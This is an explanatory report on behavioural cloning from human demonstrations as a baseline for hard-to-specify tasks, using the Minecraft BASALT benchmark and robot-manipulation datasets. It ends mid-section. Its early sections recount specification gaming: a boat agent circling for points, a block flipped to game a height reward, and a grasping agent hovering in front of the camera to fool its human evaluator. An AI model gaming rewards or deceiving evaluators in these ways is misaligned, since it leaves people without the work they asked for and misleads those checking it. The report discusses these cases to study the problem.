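# Imitation learning from human demonstrations as a baseline for tasks that are hard to specify

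## Tasks without a scoring formula, and why demonstrations are the usual first attempt

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns a task from recordings of people doing it. The simplest, behavioural cloning, trains a model to predict a person's next action from what they could see at that moment. It is an obvious method to try on hard-to-specify tasks, where people can recognise success but nobody has a reliable formula for scoring it. Summarising an article well is one example. Another is building a waterfall in the video game Minecraft and taking a nice picture of it, which is one of a set of tasks that researchers designed to study this problem.

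### The basic vocabulary

In Minecraft, the observation is the picture on the player's screen, and the action is the player's key presses and mouse movements. The game advances in ticks, twenty per second, with a new observation and a new action at each tick. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and its horizon, T, is the number of actions in it. A three-minute attempt has T = 3,600.

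A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. It assigns a probability to each possible action based on what the system has observed so far, for example 70% to walking forward, 20% to turning left, and the remaining 10% spread over the other actions. In an agent, meaning a program that plays the game, the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside it. The same terms apply to a language model, where the observation is the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and an episode is one complete answer.

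A reward function is a formula or program that scores behaviour. In reinforcement learning the agent tries things, the reward function hands out points, and training shifts the policy towards whatever earned more of them. A demonstration contains no points at all. It is a recording of a person (the demonstrator) doing the task, in the form

(o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_T, a_T),

where each o is an observation and each a is the action the person took on seeing it. The recording leaves the goal unstated. Whatever a system learns about the goal, it has to pick up from the pattern of actions.

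### What goes wrong with a hand-written reward

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for getting round the course. Clark and Amodei had assumed that a high score would go with good racing.

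The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In the boat example, the learning algorithm worked correctly, but the reward was wrong. Let R be the game score and U be a measure of what the designers cared about. R and U probably rise and fall together in the races that human players tend to run, which is why R looked like a reasonable substitute for U. But training searches a much larger space, including policies that no sensible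 player would try, and some policies in that space have a very high R and a U close to zero.

Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the problem to how reinforcement learning treats the reward function as defining the best behaviour in every possible situation. The designer wrote it with only a few situations in mind, and it is just evidence, possibly flawed, of what the designer wanted. Krakovna and colleagues point out that better algorithms can make the problem worse by finding intricate loopholes in the reward function, which a weaker algorithm may miss and so settle on something close to the intended solution.

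A designer could probably fix the CoastRunners reward, perhaps by rewarding progress around the course. Other rewards are harder to fix, even for tasks that sound trivial. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block upside down. To rule that out, the designers would also need to require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face, and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. That makes three conditions, and a designer could easily forget one.

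### Four tasks in Minecraft

Shah and colleagues wanted tasks for which this sort of patching would go on more or less forever. They created BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) and first ran it as a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. Competitors received a Minecraft environment and a short English description of each task, with no reward function. People who had read the same description then watched videos of the agents and judged which had done better.

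Minecraft was chosen deliberately because its players pursue all sorts of goals, and the intended one is much harder to infer from the game itself than in many Atari games. In those Atari games, an agent that fails to do the right thing dies or gets stuck, which reveals a lot about the goal. Agents driven only by curiosity, with no reward signal, tend to score well there.

The table paraphrases the current task descriptions from MineRL, the project that supplies the Minecraft environments. The time limits are MineRL's step limits, converted at twenty steps a second.

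| Task | Starting place | What the agent has to do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Plains | Explore, find a cave without digging down from the surface, and end the episode inside it | 3 minutes |
| MakeWaterfall | Extreme hills | Make a beautiful waterfall with a water bucket, move to a good viewpoint and take a "picture" | 5 minutes |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | A village | Build a pen with a gate next to a house, holding at least two animals of a single kind, without harming villagers or existing structures | 5 minutes |
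| BuildVillageHouse | A village | Build a house that fits the village, in a suitable spot, without damaging the village, then give a brief tour of it | 12 minutes |

Minecraft has no camera, so an agreed action counts as taking the picture. In the 2021 competition, the agent threw a snowball. In the later version, the agent ends the episode, and whatever is on the screen at that moment counts as the picture.

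A program with access to the game's internal records could check parts of these descriptions, for example by counting the animals in a pen. The competition rules prohibited this because a robot in the real world cannot look up the state of its surroundings in a database. Anyone writing a reward for "two sheep behind a fence" therefore had to compute it from what the environment supplied, which in the current benchmark is the image on the screen.

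Other parts would be hard to score even with full access. In BuildVillageHouse, for example, the agent must build "in the style of the village without damaging the village". Minecraft villages use different materials in different landscapes, and the agent starts with thirty kinds of item, from oak logs and sandstone to packed ice and cobwebs. A formula could score style by the share of blocks made of the right material, but then a shapeless heap of those blocks would get full marks. Measuring how closely the new house resembles an existing one would give an exact copy the highest score. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), which released a large set of demonstrations for the same four tasks, reprints the instructions to the demonstrators. They did not have to copy another house exactly, and the organisers were more interested in "slight deviations" within the same style. So the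 formula has to reward resemblance up to a point, and nobody has said where that point is or along which dimensions to measure resemblance.

"Without damaging the village" is also hard to turn into a formula. Counting altered blocks would penalise demonstrators for reshaping the ground to make room for the house, which they were allowed to do. A player could also cause harm by taking animals out of someone's pen while leaving nearly every block in place. The instructions listed this, attacks on villagers, and damage to houses or farms only as examples, and the organisers relied on people to fill in the rest, which people do easily. AIcrowd's *BuildVillageHouse*, the 2021 task page for competitors, adds that the house should stand "in an appropriate location", such as next to the village path. MakeWaterfall also depends on taste, since Shah and colleagues wanted agents judged partly on how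 pleasing the photograph was.

None of this proves that a formula is impossible. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, claim only that the tasks involve high-level concepts that a program cannot easily identify. The organisers also allowed competitors to write reward functions, so anyone could test how hard it was. Rough proxies do exist. Milani and colleagues use the number of right mouse clicks to estimate how many blocks a player placed, which helps them spot an agent that has built nothing. They warn against training on such numbers directly, because an agent can easily exploit them. Like the boat in the lagoon, an agent that earned points for right clicks could score well without doing the task, by littering the village with blocks and never building a house.

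### Showing and judging

People who cannot write down a specification can still convey it by demonstrating the task, or by judging the system's behavior, either picking the better of two attempts or rating a single attempt. Clark and Amodei suggested both remedies for the boat. The vast majority of people would try to finish the race, so a system that imitated them would too. A very small amount of feedback on the agent's own driving might also have been enough to stop it circling.

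Shah and colleagues use "learning from human feedback" to mean learning from any information about what the designer intends, which includes both demonstrations and people's judgments of a model's behaviour. In this report, "feedback-based training" means only training on people's judgments of the model's own behaviour, not on demonstrations.

Judging whether a task has been done has an advantage over demonstrating it, because the judge doesn't need to be able to do the task. Krakovna and colleagues also note that evaluating an outcome is often easier than specifying it. But specification gaming can still occur. In one case they describe, an agent with a grasping task learned to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled the person evaluating it.

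Demonstrations usually come first because people can't usefully compare an agent's attempts until those attempts are reasonable. An untrained policy in Minecraft mostly spins around at random, so a person asked which of two such agents built the better house has little basis for an answer. For this reason, AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the competition, suggested that competitors train on demonstrations first and comparisons second.

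Recordings also provide a lot of training data. A three-minute demonstration contains 3,600 pairs of observation and action, while a judge who watches two three-minute videos may return a single answer. This comparison overstates the advantage of demonstrations, since a great many of the pairs only show walking. People can also record demonstrations once, before training starts, whereas judgments of a model's own behaviour can go out of date as the model changes.

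### Behavioural cloning and its origin

Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation. Each training example pairs an observation with the action the demonstrator took, and training raises the probability that the policy gives to that action. When the policy is a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, the same procedure is usually called supervised fine-tuning.

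Shah and colleagues credit the method to a 1991 paper by Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University. It grew out of his work in the late 1980s on ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van along roads. *ALVINN*, his 1988 conference paper, describes training the first version on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the curve that would bring the vehicle back to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. Pomerleau had not yet trained the network on real images while a person drove, but he hoped to.

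*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) describes a person driving a van while a network trains. The input is the current camera image, shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels, and the target is the direction in which the person is steering. This is already behavioural cloning in the modern sense, because each example pairs one observation with one human action and there is no reward function.

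His motive was different from that of the BASALT organisers. Road-following is fairly easy to score by measuring how far the van is from the middle of the road, but seeing the road was hard. In the traditional approach, a programmer had to decide which features of the image mattered, write detectors for them, and work out how to steer from their positions, then repeat the process for each new type of road. Imitation let the network learn the features instead. It is useful for tasks that nobody can score for the same reason, because the programmer supplies examples of the right action and never has to say what makes it right.

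### Three meanings of "baseline"

Researchers call a clone a "baseline" in three senses, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A baseline is usually a score that a more sophisticated method has to beat. Milani and colleagues include a clone for this purpose in their fixed set of 17 agents, along with thirteen competition entries, two human experts and an agent that acts at random. Beating the clone means more if it was built carefully. AIcrowd described the 2021 clones as straightforward, and intended them mostly to show competitors how very simple models perform. The clones used only the screen image and had no memory, so they could not reliably distinguish a waterfall they had made from one they had found. The organisers published a list of improvements they had not yet tried. A narrow win over such a clone might mean that the new method is good, or only that nobody had spent much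 time tuning the clone.

A baseline can also be the policy from which further training starts, as the clone is when developers train first on demonstrations and then on comparisons. A clone that does the task badly may still work well as a starting point if its attempts are good enough for a judge to tell apart.

Finally, the clone can serve as a reference that further training stays close to. When developers train a language model on human judgments, the score typically comes from a reward model, a network that predicts what human judges would say. Its predictions are less reliable for behaviour unlike anything the judges saw. To limit how far the language model moves toward such behaviour, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the score that grows as its action probabilities move away from the clone's. They usually measure this distance with the KL divergence, a standard measure of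 how far one probability distribution is from another.

The same network can fill all three roles, which affects how to interpret a comparison between methods. If an agent starts from a clone, trains on human judgments with a penalty for straying from that clone, and then beats it, the judgments have added something to the demonstrations. Testing whether judgments could have replaced the demonstrations would require training a second agent on judgments alone.

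## What a demonstration dataset records and what it leaves out

Milani and colleagues released 13,928 videos of demonstrations for the four BASALT tasks, or 361 hours of play. The recorder saved one image and one action at every game tick, for a total of 26 million image-action pairs. Each image is the player's screen at 640 by 360 pixels, and each action lists the keys the player was pressing and how far the mouse moved. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a retrospective on the 2022 competition, gives a total of over 600 hours. The lower figure fits the number of pairs, since 361 hours at twenty ticks a second is almost exactly 26 million ticks.

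Twenty paid players and three of the organisers made the recordings between April and July 2022. The paid players earned $20 an hour and had all recorded Minecraft play for other projects. They received written instructions and an example video for each task.

| Task | Episodes | Hours | Average length | Player ended the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 5,466 | 91 | 60 seconds | 93% |
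| MakeWaterfall | 4,176 | 97 | 84 seconds | 98% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 2,708 | 89 | 119 seconds | 95% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 778 | 85 | 391 seconds | 92% |
| All four | 13,128 | 361 | 99 seconds | 95% |

(There are more videos than episodes because the recorder started a new file every five minutes.)

The tasks have similar hours of demonstrations but very different numbers of episodes, with seven cave searches for every house. An average house takes about 7,800 image-action pairs, most of them nearly identical to the pair before. That is plenty of data for learning how to place a block. But a player typically decides where in the village to put the house only once per episode, so there are roughly 778 examples of that decision.

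Milani and colleagues label the last column "success", but it only measures whether the player ended the episode by hand rather than dying or running out of time, so the 95% is a completion rate, not a measure of quality. A player who built an ugly house in the middle of a path and quit would count as a success. So does a player who quit a cave search after less than two seconds, probably through a misclick. In 67 episodes that don't count as successes, the player found a cave, explored it, left, and went looking for more caves without quitting. All 67 files carry the same pseudonym, so they probably come from one person's misunderstanding.

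Milani and colleagues estimate that such oddities make up less than 1% of the data. They published the recordings without cleaning them and did not watch all of them. In the human comparisons released with the dataset, people rated competing agents, not these demonstrations.

### How recordings carry the goal

No recording states the goal, so a clone can learn it only from patterns across recordings. If nearly every pen has a gate, a gate is probably required. If houses in similar villages have doors in different places, the position probably doesn't matter much. If no player ever attacks a villager, attacking villagers may be against the rules.

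Each of these inferences can fail. Players had instructions not to dig down from the surface to find a cave, so the recordings should contain little digging. But the recordings would look much the same if digging were allowed and players had found it quicker to walk. The difference only matters when players can't find a cave by walking, and the recordings are little help in that situation.

Exceptions are even harder to infer from a recording. Players were allowed to kill an animal of the wrong kind if it wandered into the pen by accident. Without knowing that rule, someone watching a player lure in two sheep and then kill a chicken might think the player was hunting for food.

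Differences between the houses are ambiguous too. Some were welcome, since players did not have to copy an existing house exactly, but houses also differ because villages differ and because some players are better builders. If one house in ten has no windows, it may be impossible to tell from the recordings alone whether the builder left them out on purpose or forgot them. Behavioural cloning raises the probability of whatever the players did, whether it was a requirement, a habit or a mistake.

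### What the recordings lack

The most obvious omission is the players' reasons for their actions. The job advertisement asked for people with microphones because the recruiters originally wanted narrated play. Milani and colleagues did not request narration for the BASALT tasks and do not plan to release any that the recorder picked up.

In the OpenAI project *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) found that 35% of the actions in human Minecraft play are null actions, with no key pressed and no mouse movement. The player might be waiting for something in the game to finish, or getting a glass of water. The dataset records the same action in both cases, without the reason for it. Early clones in the project often took null actions more than 95% of the time. Removing null actions from the training data generally helped the clones craft more items. Removing only runs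 of three or more null actions worked slightly better than removing all of them, perhaps because very short pauses are part of playing well.

Demonstrations only partly reveal the demonstrator's plans. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, note that people may act on what happened earlier in the episode as well as on what they see now. In one of their simulated tasks, two robot arms have to move a hammer from a closed container to a bin, passing it from one arm to the other. Using the same 200 demonstrations, a clone that saw only the current state succeeded 17% of the time, and one with a memory of earlier states succeeded 71% of the time. This suggests that much of the information explaining the demonstrator's actions was spread across several frames of the recording.

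The alternatives a player rejected leave even less trace. A player may consider two sites for a house and reject one because it is too close to a farm. The recording shows only a house on the other site, and perhaps a moment of looking around.

Demonstrations also contain few recoveries, because skilled people seldom need them. For example, a player who avoids ravines doesn't show how to climb out of one. Accidents may not provide examples either. In one FindCave episode, the player fell into a ravine and died within five seconds. A clone will make mistakes that its demonstrators didn't, and it will have few examples of how to recover unless someone has deliberately collected corrections.

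### Does the demonstrator's skill matter?

Nobody has graded the BASALT players, so the best evidence on demonstrators' skill comes from robotics. Mandlekar and colleagues built robomimic, a collection of demonstrations by people controlling robot arms remotely. For several tasks, one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations. Another six operators, two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, recorded 50 each. This let the researchers train clones on different mixtures and compare them. The table gives success rates for Square, a simulated task in which the arm must pick up a square nut and fit it over a rod.

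| Training data | Clone without memory | Clone with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 100 demonstrations, inexperienced operators | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| 100 demonstrations, experienced operators | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Both of these sets together | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| 300 demonstrations, all six operators | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| 200 demonstrations, one experienced operator | 78.7% | 84.0% |

Skill clearly matters, since both clones performed much better when trained on a hundred good demonstrations than on a hundred poor ones. Consistency seems to matter too. The single operator's 200 demonstrations produced better clones than the mixed group's 300, which Mandlekar and colleagues attribute to both weaker demonstrations in the mixed group and people solving the task in different ways.

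More surprisingly, adding the inexperienced operators' data to the experienced operators' data made the clone without memory 12 points worse and the clone with memory 7 points better. So the value of a demonstration for training depends on the policy that learns from it. Perhaps a policy with memory can infer from the last few movements which way of doing the task is under way, and continue with it.

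These figures are somewhat optimistic. Each is the best success rate a policy reached at any point in training, averaged over three runs, and a user without a reliable way to score the policy could not tell which point that was.

### Throwing out the bad demonstrations

If poor demonstrations can do harm, one remedy is to remove them, which researchers call curation. They have proposed many ways to score demonstrations automatically, and some of the reported gains are large. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) uses influence functions to estimate how much each demonstration helped or hurt the trained policy. On real robots, policies trained on the selected data succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the best competing method.

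Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a more sceptical picture in *CuraEval*. They tested several other selection methods on the six-operator robomimic data, using each to keep 25%, 50% or 75% of the 300 demonstrations. They then trained new policies on the selected demonstrations and compared them with policies trained on random subsets of the same size and with policies trained on all 300.

On the Square task, training on all 300 demonstrations gave 79.7% success, compared with 76.5% for the shortest half and 70.7% for a random half. None of the selected subsets significantly beat the full dataset, although the uncertainty was too large to rule out gains of several percentage points. One method, which favoured demonstrations with unusually shaped movements, did worse than random selection. Training on the 75 demonstrations (25%) it kept gave 41.7% success, while three random subsets of the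 same size gave about 60%. Of those 75, 51 came from the less skilled operators and two from the most skilled.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) likewise reports that intuitive measures of quality sometimes do worse than random selection. Part of the trouble is that a score may not measure what its name suggests. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) proposed a score based on the frequencies in the robot's movement, intended for data from non-expert users. Xu and colleagues worked through the algebra. For a demonstration with T recorded positions x(t), the score is

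W = T · Σ‖x(t)‖² = T² · (average of ‖x(t)‖²).

Shuffling the positions into a random order leaves W unchanged, so a smooth movement and a jerky one through the same positions get the same W. The average on the right varies by only a few percent between demonstrations of the same task, so nearly all the variation in W comes from T². On Square, ranking demonstrations by W was almost identical to ranking them by length, with a correlation of 0.999.

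The way researchers measure success can also create an apparent gain. Xu and colleagues first scored each policy at its best point in training, over 50 attempts. Keeping only the shortest 75% of demonstrations appeared to raise success from 76.7% to 86.7%. When they scored the final policy over 200 attempts, with a different evaluation seed, success was 80.5% with all the data and 79.5% with the selection. This is a good reason to be cautious about large gains from curation, including the one from influence functions, which Xu and colleagues did not retest.

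These methods would probably not transfer to BASALT anyway. Every demonstration in the *CuraEval* experiments was successful, so a short one usually came from a skilled operator. In BASALT, the shortest demonstrations include misclicks, and a player may finish a house quickly by leaving out the details that make it look right. CUPID, the one influence method that Xu and colleagues tested, compares the policy's successful attempts with its failed ones. That requires a test for success, so in BASALT people would have to judge the attempts first.

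### How many demonstrations are enough?

Easy tasks can require surprisingly few demonstrations. Mandlekar and colleagues found that a fifth of the data was enough for 75% to 100% success at lifting a cube or moving a can, but performance on the harder tasks dropped sharply with the same reduction.

*The Curse of Precision* (2026) fitted a curve to this kind of relationship on three simulated tasks. The failure rate fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations N, roughly

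failure rate ≈ a · N^(−b),

where a and b depend on the task. If b were 0.5, for example, halving the failures would take four times as many demonstrations. Tasks that demanded more precision also needed more data. However, the demonstrators were scripts and a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so the curves leave out the inconsistency of human operators.

Adding variety is often a better use of effort than adding repetitions. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) trained 76 policies on different portions of 1,600 demonstrations per task, varying the number of objects and the number of demonstrations per object. In a rubbish-disposal task, halving the demonstrations made a noticeable difference with four objects but almost none with sixteen. Performance levelled off towards its maximum, and a power law described it only approximately. *Teach and Grow* (2026), summarising earlier large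 experiments, also concludes that diversity is often more useful than repeated samples of the same condition.

This suggests that hours of recording are a poor measure of a dataset for BuildVillageHouse. The number of different villages, sites and building styles would probably be a better measure, and a thousand more recordings from one desert village might add very little.

### Making demonstrations out of ordinary video

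People have posted far more Minecraft play online than anyone could afford to commission. These videos contain the observations but not the key presses and mouse movements, so behavioural cloning cannot use them directly. Baker and colleagues worked around this in 2022 by training a separate model to fill in the missing actions.

An inverse dynamics model looks at a stretch of video and estimates which action the player took at each moment. Unlike a policy, it can look at what happened next. For a clip of N frames, the two models estimate

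- inverse dynamics model: p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_N)
- policy: π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ).

A player's action is much easier to infer when the next frame is available. If the view swings left between one frame and the next, the player moved the mouse left. Predicting that movement beforehand would require guessing what the player wanted to look at.

Baker and colleagues trained their inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of play by contractors whose actions were recorded. On contractor play held out from training, the model identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movement. They then collected about 270,000 hours of video from the web and filtered out material such as other game modes and frames overlaid with logos or the player's face, which left about 70,000 hours. They used the model to label this footage with actions, then trained a policy on it by ordinary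 behavioural cloning, which took nine days on 720 graphics processors.

The resulting clone could chop down trees, swim, hunt animals and turn logs into planks, but it was much less productive than the contractors. In an hour of play, it made an average of 0.19 crafting tables, which are needed to make most further items, while a contractor made an average of 5.44.

After a second round of cloning on narrower data, about 420 hours of contractors building basic houses, the clone made 213 times as many crafting tables as before and began making stone tools. A second round on narrower web videos, which showed the start of new games, improved its existing skills but produced no new ones. When Baker and colleagues repeated the house-building round on clones first trained on different amounts of web video, only the clone trained on the full 70,000 hours made stone tools.

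They also continued training with reinforcement learning, using a hand-written reward for each step towards a diamond pickaxe. The agent made one in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. Without a penalty for diverging from the original clone, the agent's progress stalled early, probably because it forgot skills before it had a chance to use them.

The labelling was cheap by comparison. Baker and colleagues estimated that 100 hours of contractor play, costing about $2,000, would have been enough for most of their results. But the method requires the person in the video and the agent to have the same controls. A video of someone washing a cup contains no commands for a robot's motors. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that using features learned from human video still requires robot data or a suitable way to turn those features into actions.

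Inverse dynamics also recovers only the players' actions. Their goals are still missing, as they were in the contractor recordings, and the basic VPT clone could not take a request for a particular task. Baker and colleagues tried giving it the videos' captions, which made it weakly steerable. For the 2022 BASALT competition, the organisers instead trained it further on the demonstrations for each task. Its general skills carried over well enough that all that year's agents could navigate the world. They differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently.

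## How behavioural cloning turns recordings into a policy

In behavioural cloning, training adjusts the numbers inside the policy's network, θ, to lower the loss

L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σ log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ),

where the sum runs over all N recorded pairs of observation and action. This is the average negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions, also known as the cross-entropy loss. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A pair adds nothing to the sum if the policy was certain of the action the player took. It adds 0.69 nats if the policy gave that action a probability of 50%, 4.6 nats at 1%, and more without limit as the probability approaches zero.

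The formula does not depend on how the episode turned out. It gives equal weight to a misclick, a carefully placed door, and each of the hundreds of steps the player spent walking around between the two.

### Matching everything the demonstrators did

Suppose there is unlimited data, and let π_D be the demonstrators' own policy, meaning the share of the time they take each action on seeing a given observation. For a single observation o, the expected loss splits into two parts:

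−Σₐ π_D(a | o) log π_θ(a | o) = H(π_D) + KL(π_D ‖ π_θ).

H(π_D) is the entropy of the demonstrators' choices, which measures how unpredictable people are in that situation. Training can't change it. The KL divergence is

KL(π_D ‖ π_θ) = Σₐ π_D(a | o) log [π_D(a | o) / π_θ(a | o)],

which is zero if the policy matches the demonstrators exactly and positive otherwise. So lowering the loss is the same thing as lowering the KL divergence from the demonstrators to the policy, averaged over the observations in the recordings. Baker and colleagues describe their own large-scale cloning as training a model to mimic the distribution of behaviour in the data, and this is literally what the loss measures.

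The KL divergence isn't symmetric, so the order of the two policies matters. Suppose people walking towards an obstacle pass it on the left half the time and on the right otherwise. The table compares two imperfect clones.

| | Left | Straight on | Right | KL from people to clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 0% | 50% | |
| Clone A | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.22 nats |
| Clone B | 99% | 0% | 1% | 1.61 nats |

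Clone A walks into the obstacle one time in five and clone B never does, but clone A has a much lower loss. This is because the loss penalises a policy heavily for giving a low probability to something people do, but only mildly for giving some probability to something they never do. Swapping the human's policy and the clone's policy in the formula would reverse the ranking, because any probability on an action people never take would then make the loss infinite.

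A clone trained this way therefore assigns probability to everything the demonstrators did, including their mistakes. The clone with the lowest possible loss would make those mistakes exactly as often as they did. When a clone can't fit the demonstrators exactly, it tends to give too much probability to actions they rarely or never took rather than leave out actions they did take.

### When the average of two good actions is a bad one

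Some actions are numbers, such as a steering angle or a mouse movement, and the obvious loss for predicting a number is squared error. This works badly when people have more than one good option. Say half of them steer 20 degrees to the left of the obstacle (−20) and half steer 20 degrees to the right (+20). The expected squared error of a prediction a is

½(a + 20)² + ½(a − 20)² = a² + 400.

The error is lowest at a = 0, which steers straight into the obstacle. Steering correctly to either side gives an error of 800, twice the error at a = 0.

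Squared error is the same log-likelihood loss applied to a policy of a restricted shape. If the policy is a bell curve of fixed width centred on its prediction, its negative log-likelihood is the squared error times a constant, plus another constant. A bell curve has only one peak, so when demonstrators split into two groups that act differently, the best fit is centred between them, on an action that nobody took.

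One solution is to divide the range of actions into discrete options and predict a probability for each. The clone can then assign 50% to left, 50% to right and nothing to the middle. Amiranashvili, Dorka and colleagues did this in *Scaling Imitation Learning in Minecraft* (2020) for agents that had to make an iron pickaxe. They replaced free mouse movement with a fixed turn of 22.5 degrees in each direction. Together with eight keys for moving and attacking, this gave 1,280 possible combinations. They reduced these to 112 by allowing at most three movement actions at once and removing redundant pairs, such as turning left and right together.

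AIcrowd describes a similar step in the 2021 BASALT baseline, taken for an additional reason. A continuous action has a probability density instead of a probability, and a density can be far above 1. Its logarithm can therefore be on a different scale from the logarithms for key presses, so one part of the action can dominate the loss. Reducing camera movement to up/down and left/right made the scales more comparable.

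Limiting the agent to a fixed set of actions makes it less precise. If it can only turn 22.5 degrees at a time, it can't make small corrections to its aim. Smaller turns would help, but the number of combinations of controls grows quickly. Predicting each control separately keeps that number down but brings back the averaging problem in another form. If half the players step left while looking left, and the other half step right while looking right, two independent predictions will combine a left step with a look to the right a quarter of the time.

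Diffusion policies, which are common in robotics, keep the action continuous. During training, a program adds random noise to each demonstrated action, and the network learns to estimate the noise from the observation and the noisy action. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time until a clean action is left. In the obstacle example, starting values on the left mostly end up near −20 and those on the right near +20, with hardly any at zero. The disadvantage is that the network usually has to run several times for every action.

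An agent that can represent both options may still switch between them. A clone without memory samples a new action at every tick, so it may start to the left and change direction a twentieth of a second later. Usually it keeps going left after the first few steps, because the view has shifted and most people who saw that view continued left. But some choices, such as which of two building styles the player has in mind, have no visible effect for a while.

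UniTeam, which came second in the 2022 BASALT competition, avoided the problem by copying one person at a time. As Milani and colleagues describe it, the agent searched the demonstrations for the situation most similar to its own and replayed the actions that followed. It searched again after 128 steps (about six seconds), or earlier if the two situations had become too different. Another remedy, action chunking, has the policy predict a short sequence of actions at once.

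### One step in 1,680

The loss counts every step equally, but some steps matter much more to the task than others. MakeWaterfall is the clearest example. Its average demonstration lasts 84 seconds, or 1,680 steps at twenty steps a second. If the player pours the water in exactly one of those steps, that step gets only 1/1,680 of the weight in the demonstration's loss.

Now take a clone that has learned nothing about when to pour. It gives pouring its base rate of 1/1,680 at every step, including the one where the player did it. On that step it loses

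−log(1/1,680) = 7.4 nats,

which is a bad miss. But spread over the episode, it comes to 7.4/1,680, or about 0.004 nats per step. That is nearly all that the clone could gain by learning to predict the pour perfectly. It could gain just as much by raising the probability it gives to the right action on ordinary steps from 90% to 90.4%. Since the ordinary steps supply almost all the examples, training will probably find that improvement first.

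If the base-rate clone samples its actions from the probabilities, it still has about a 63% chance of pouring at least once in an average episode. However, it would pour at a random moment, most likely while moving somewhere else.

This fits Shah and colleagues' report that the 2021 baseline for MakeWaterfall learned to go near waterfalls, presumably to take pictures of them, but typically didn't create any. They presume this was because "place water" actions made up a tiny share of the demonstrations. The 2021 dataset also contained only 40 to 80 demonstrations per task, so if each had one pour, the clone had at most 80 examples from which to learn what a good spot for a waterfall looks like.

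Rarity may not be the whole explanation, because the 2021 baseline couldn't reliably distinguish its own waterfalls from natural ones. Most demonstrators who saw a waterfall had probably just built it and were about to photograph it. A memoryless clone that comes across a natural waterfall should therefore photograph it too, even if pouring were common. Shah and colleagues offer their explanation only as a presumption, and separating the two explanations would require retraining the baseline with one change at a time.

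Right clicks aren't especially rare in the later MakeWaterfall recordings, where Milani and colleagues counted between 20 and 40 per episode. Players also right-click to place blocks, so the clone has to distinguish the rare click made with the water bucket in hand, in a good place, from all the clicks that put down cobblestone.

All this makes the loss a poor guide to how well a clone does the task. Amiranashvili and colleagues could check this because the pickaxe task has a reward function. They tracked the agent's score alongside the loss on the training data and on held-out recordings. Neither loss followed the score closely. The held-out loss rose during training, which is normally a clear sign that a model is memorising its training data, but the score kept improving. They attribute the rising loss to human players being too varied to predict reliably.

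The obstacle example illustrates how this can happen. Two clones can both get past the obstacle every time, even if one goes left 95% of the time and the other splits evenly between left and right. On demonstrations from new people, half of whom go right, the first has an average loss of 1.52 nats and the second has 0.69.

Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki (2020) also found in *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* that their clone's performance varied significantly depending on when they stopped training. On BASALT, finding the best stopping point would mean having people watch several saved versions play.

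### The two BASALT baselines

The organisers supplied a clone as a baseline in both years, but the two had little in common beyond the loss.

| | 2021 baseline | 2022 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Trained only on the task's demonstrations | Pretrained VPT model, then cloning on the task's demonstrations |
| Demonstrations | 40 to 80 per task | Hundreds to thousands per task |
| Input | Current image, no memory | Current and earlier images |
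| Controls | Simplified actions, with the camera reduced to up/down and left/right | Keyboard and mouse, much as a person plays |

The 2021 pipeline used close to the simplest form of behavioural cloning. Three of the four environments supplied information besides the image, but the baseline ignored it so that the same code would run on all four. AIcrowd promised competitors that they could train a baseline in a couple of hours.

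*basalt-2022-behavioural-cloning-baseline*, kandi's directory entry for the 2022 baseline code, lists the "1x width" VPT model among the files to download. This was the smallest of several VPT widths.

The differences between the two years can't all be credited to pretraining, because 2022 also had far more demonstrations and different game controls. AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* (2022) announces a new version of the simulator with human-level observations and actions. Crafting, for example, used to take a single command but now required opening the inventory screen and making a sequence of mouse movements and clicks, which made cloning harder in some ways.

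The policy starts from a pretrained network because a new one would have to use most of its 40 to 80 demonstrations to learn what trees, water and cliffs look like and how to walk past them. A pretrained network already predicts walking well, so the steps particular to the task make up more of its remaining loss, though still a small part.

### Changing the data, the loss and the policy

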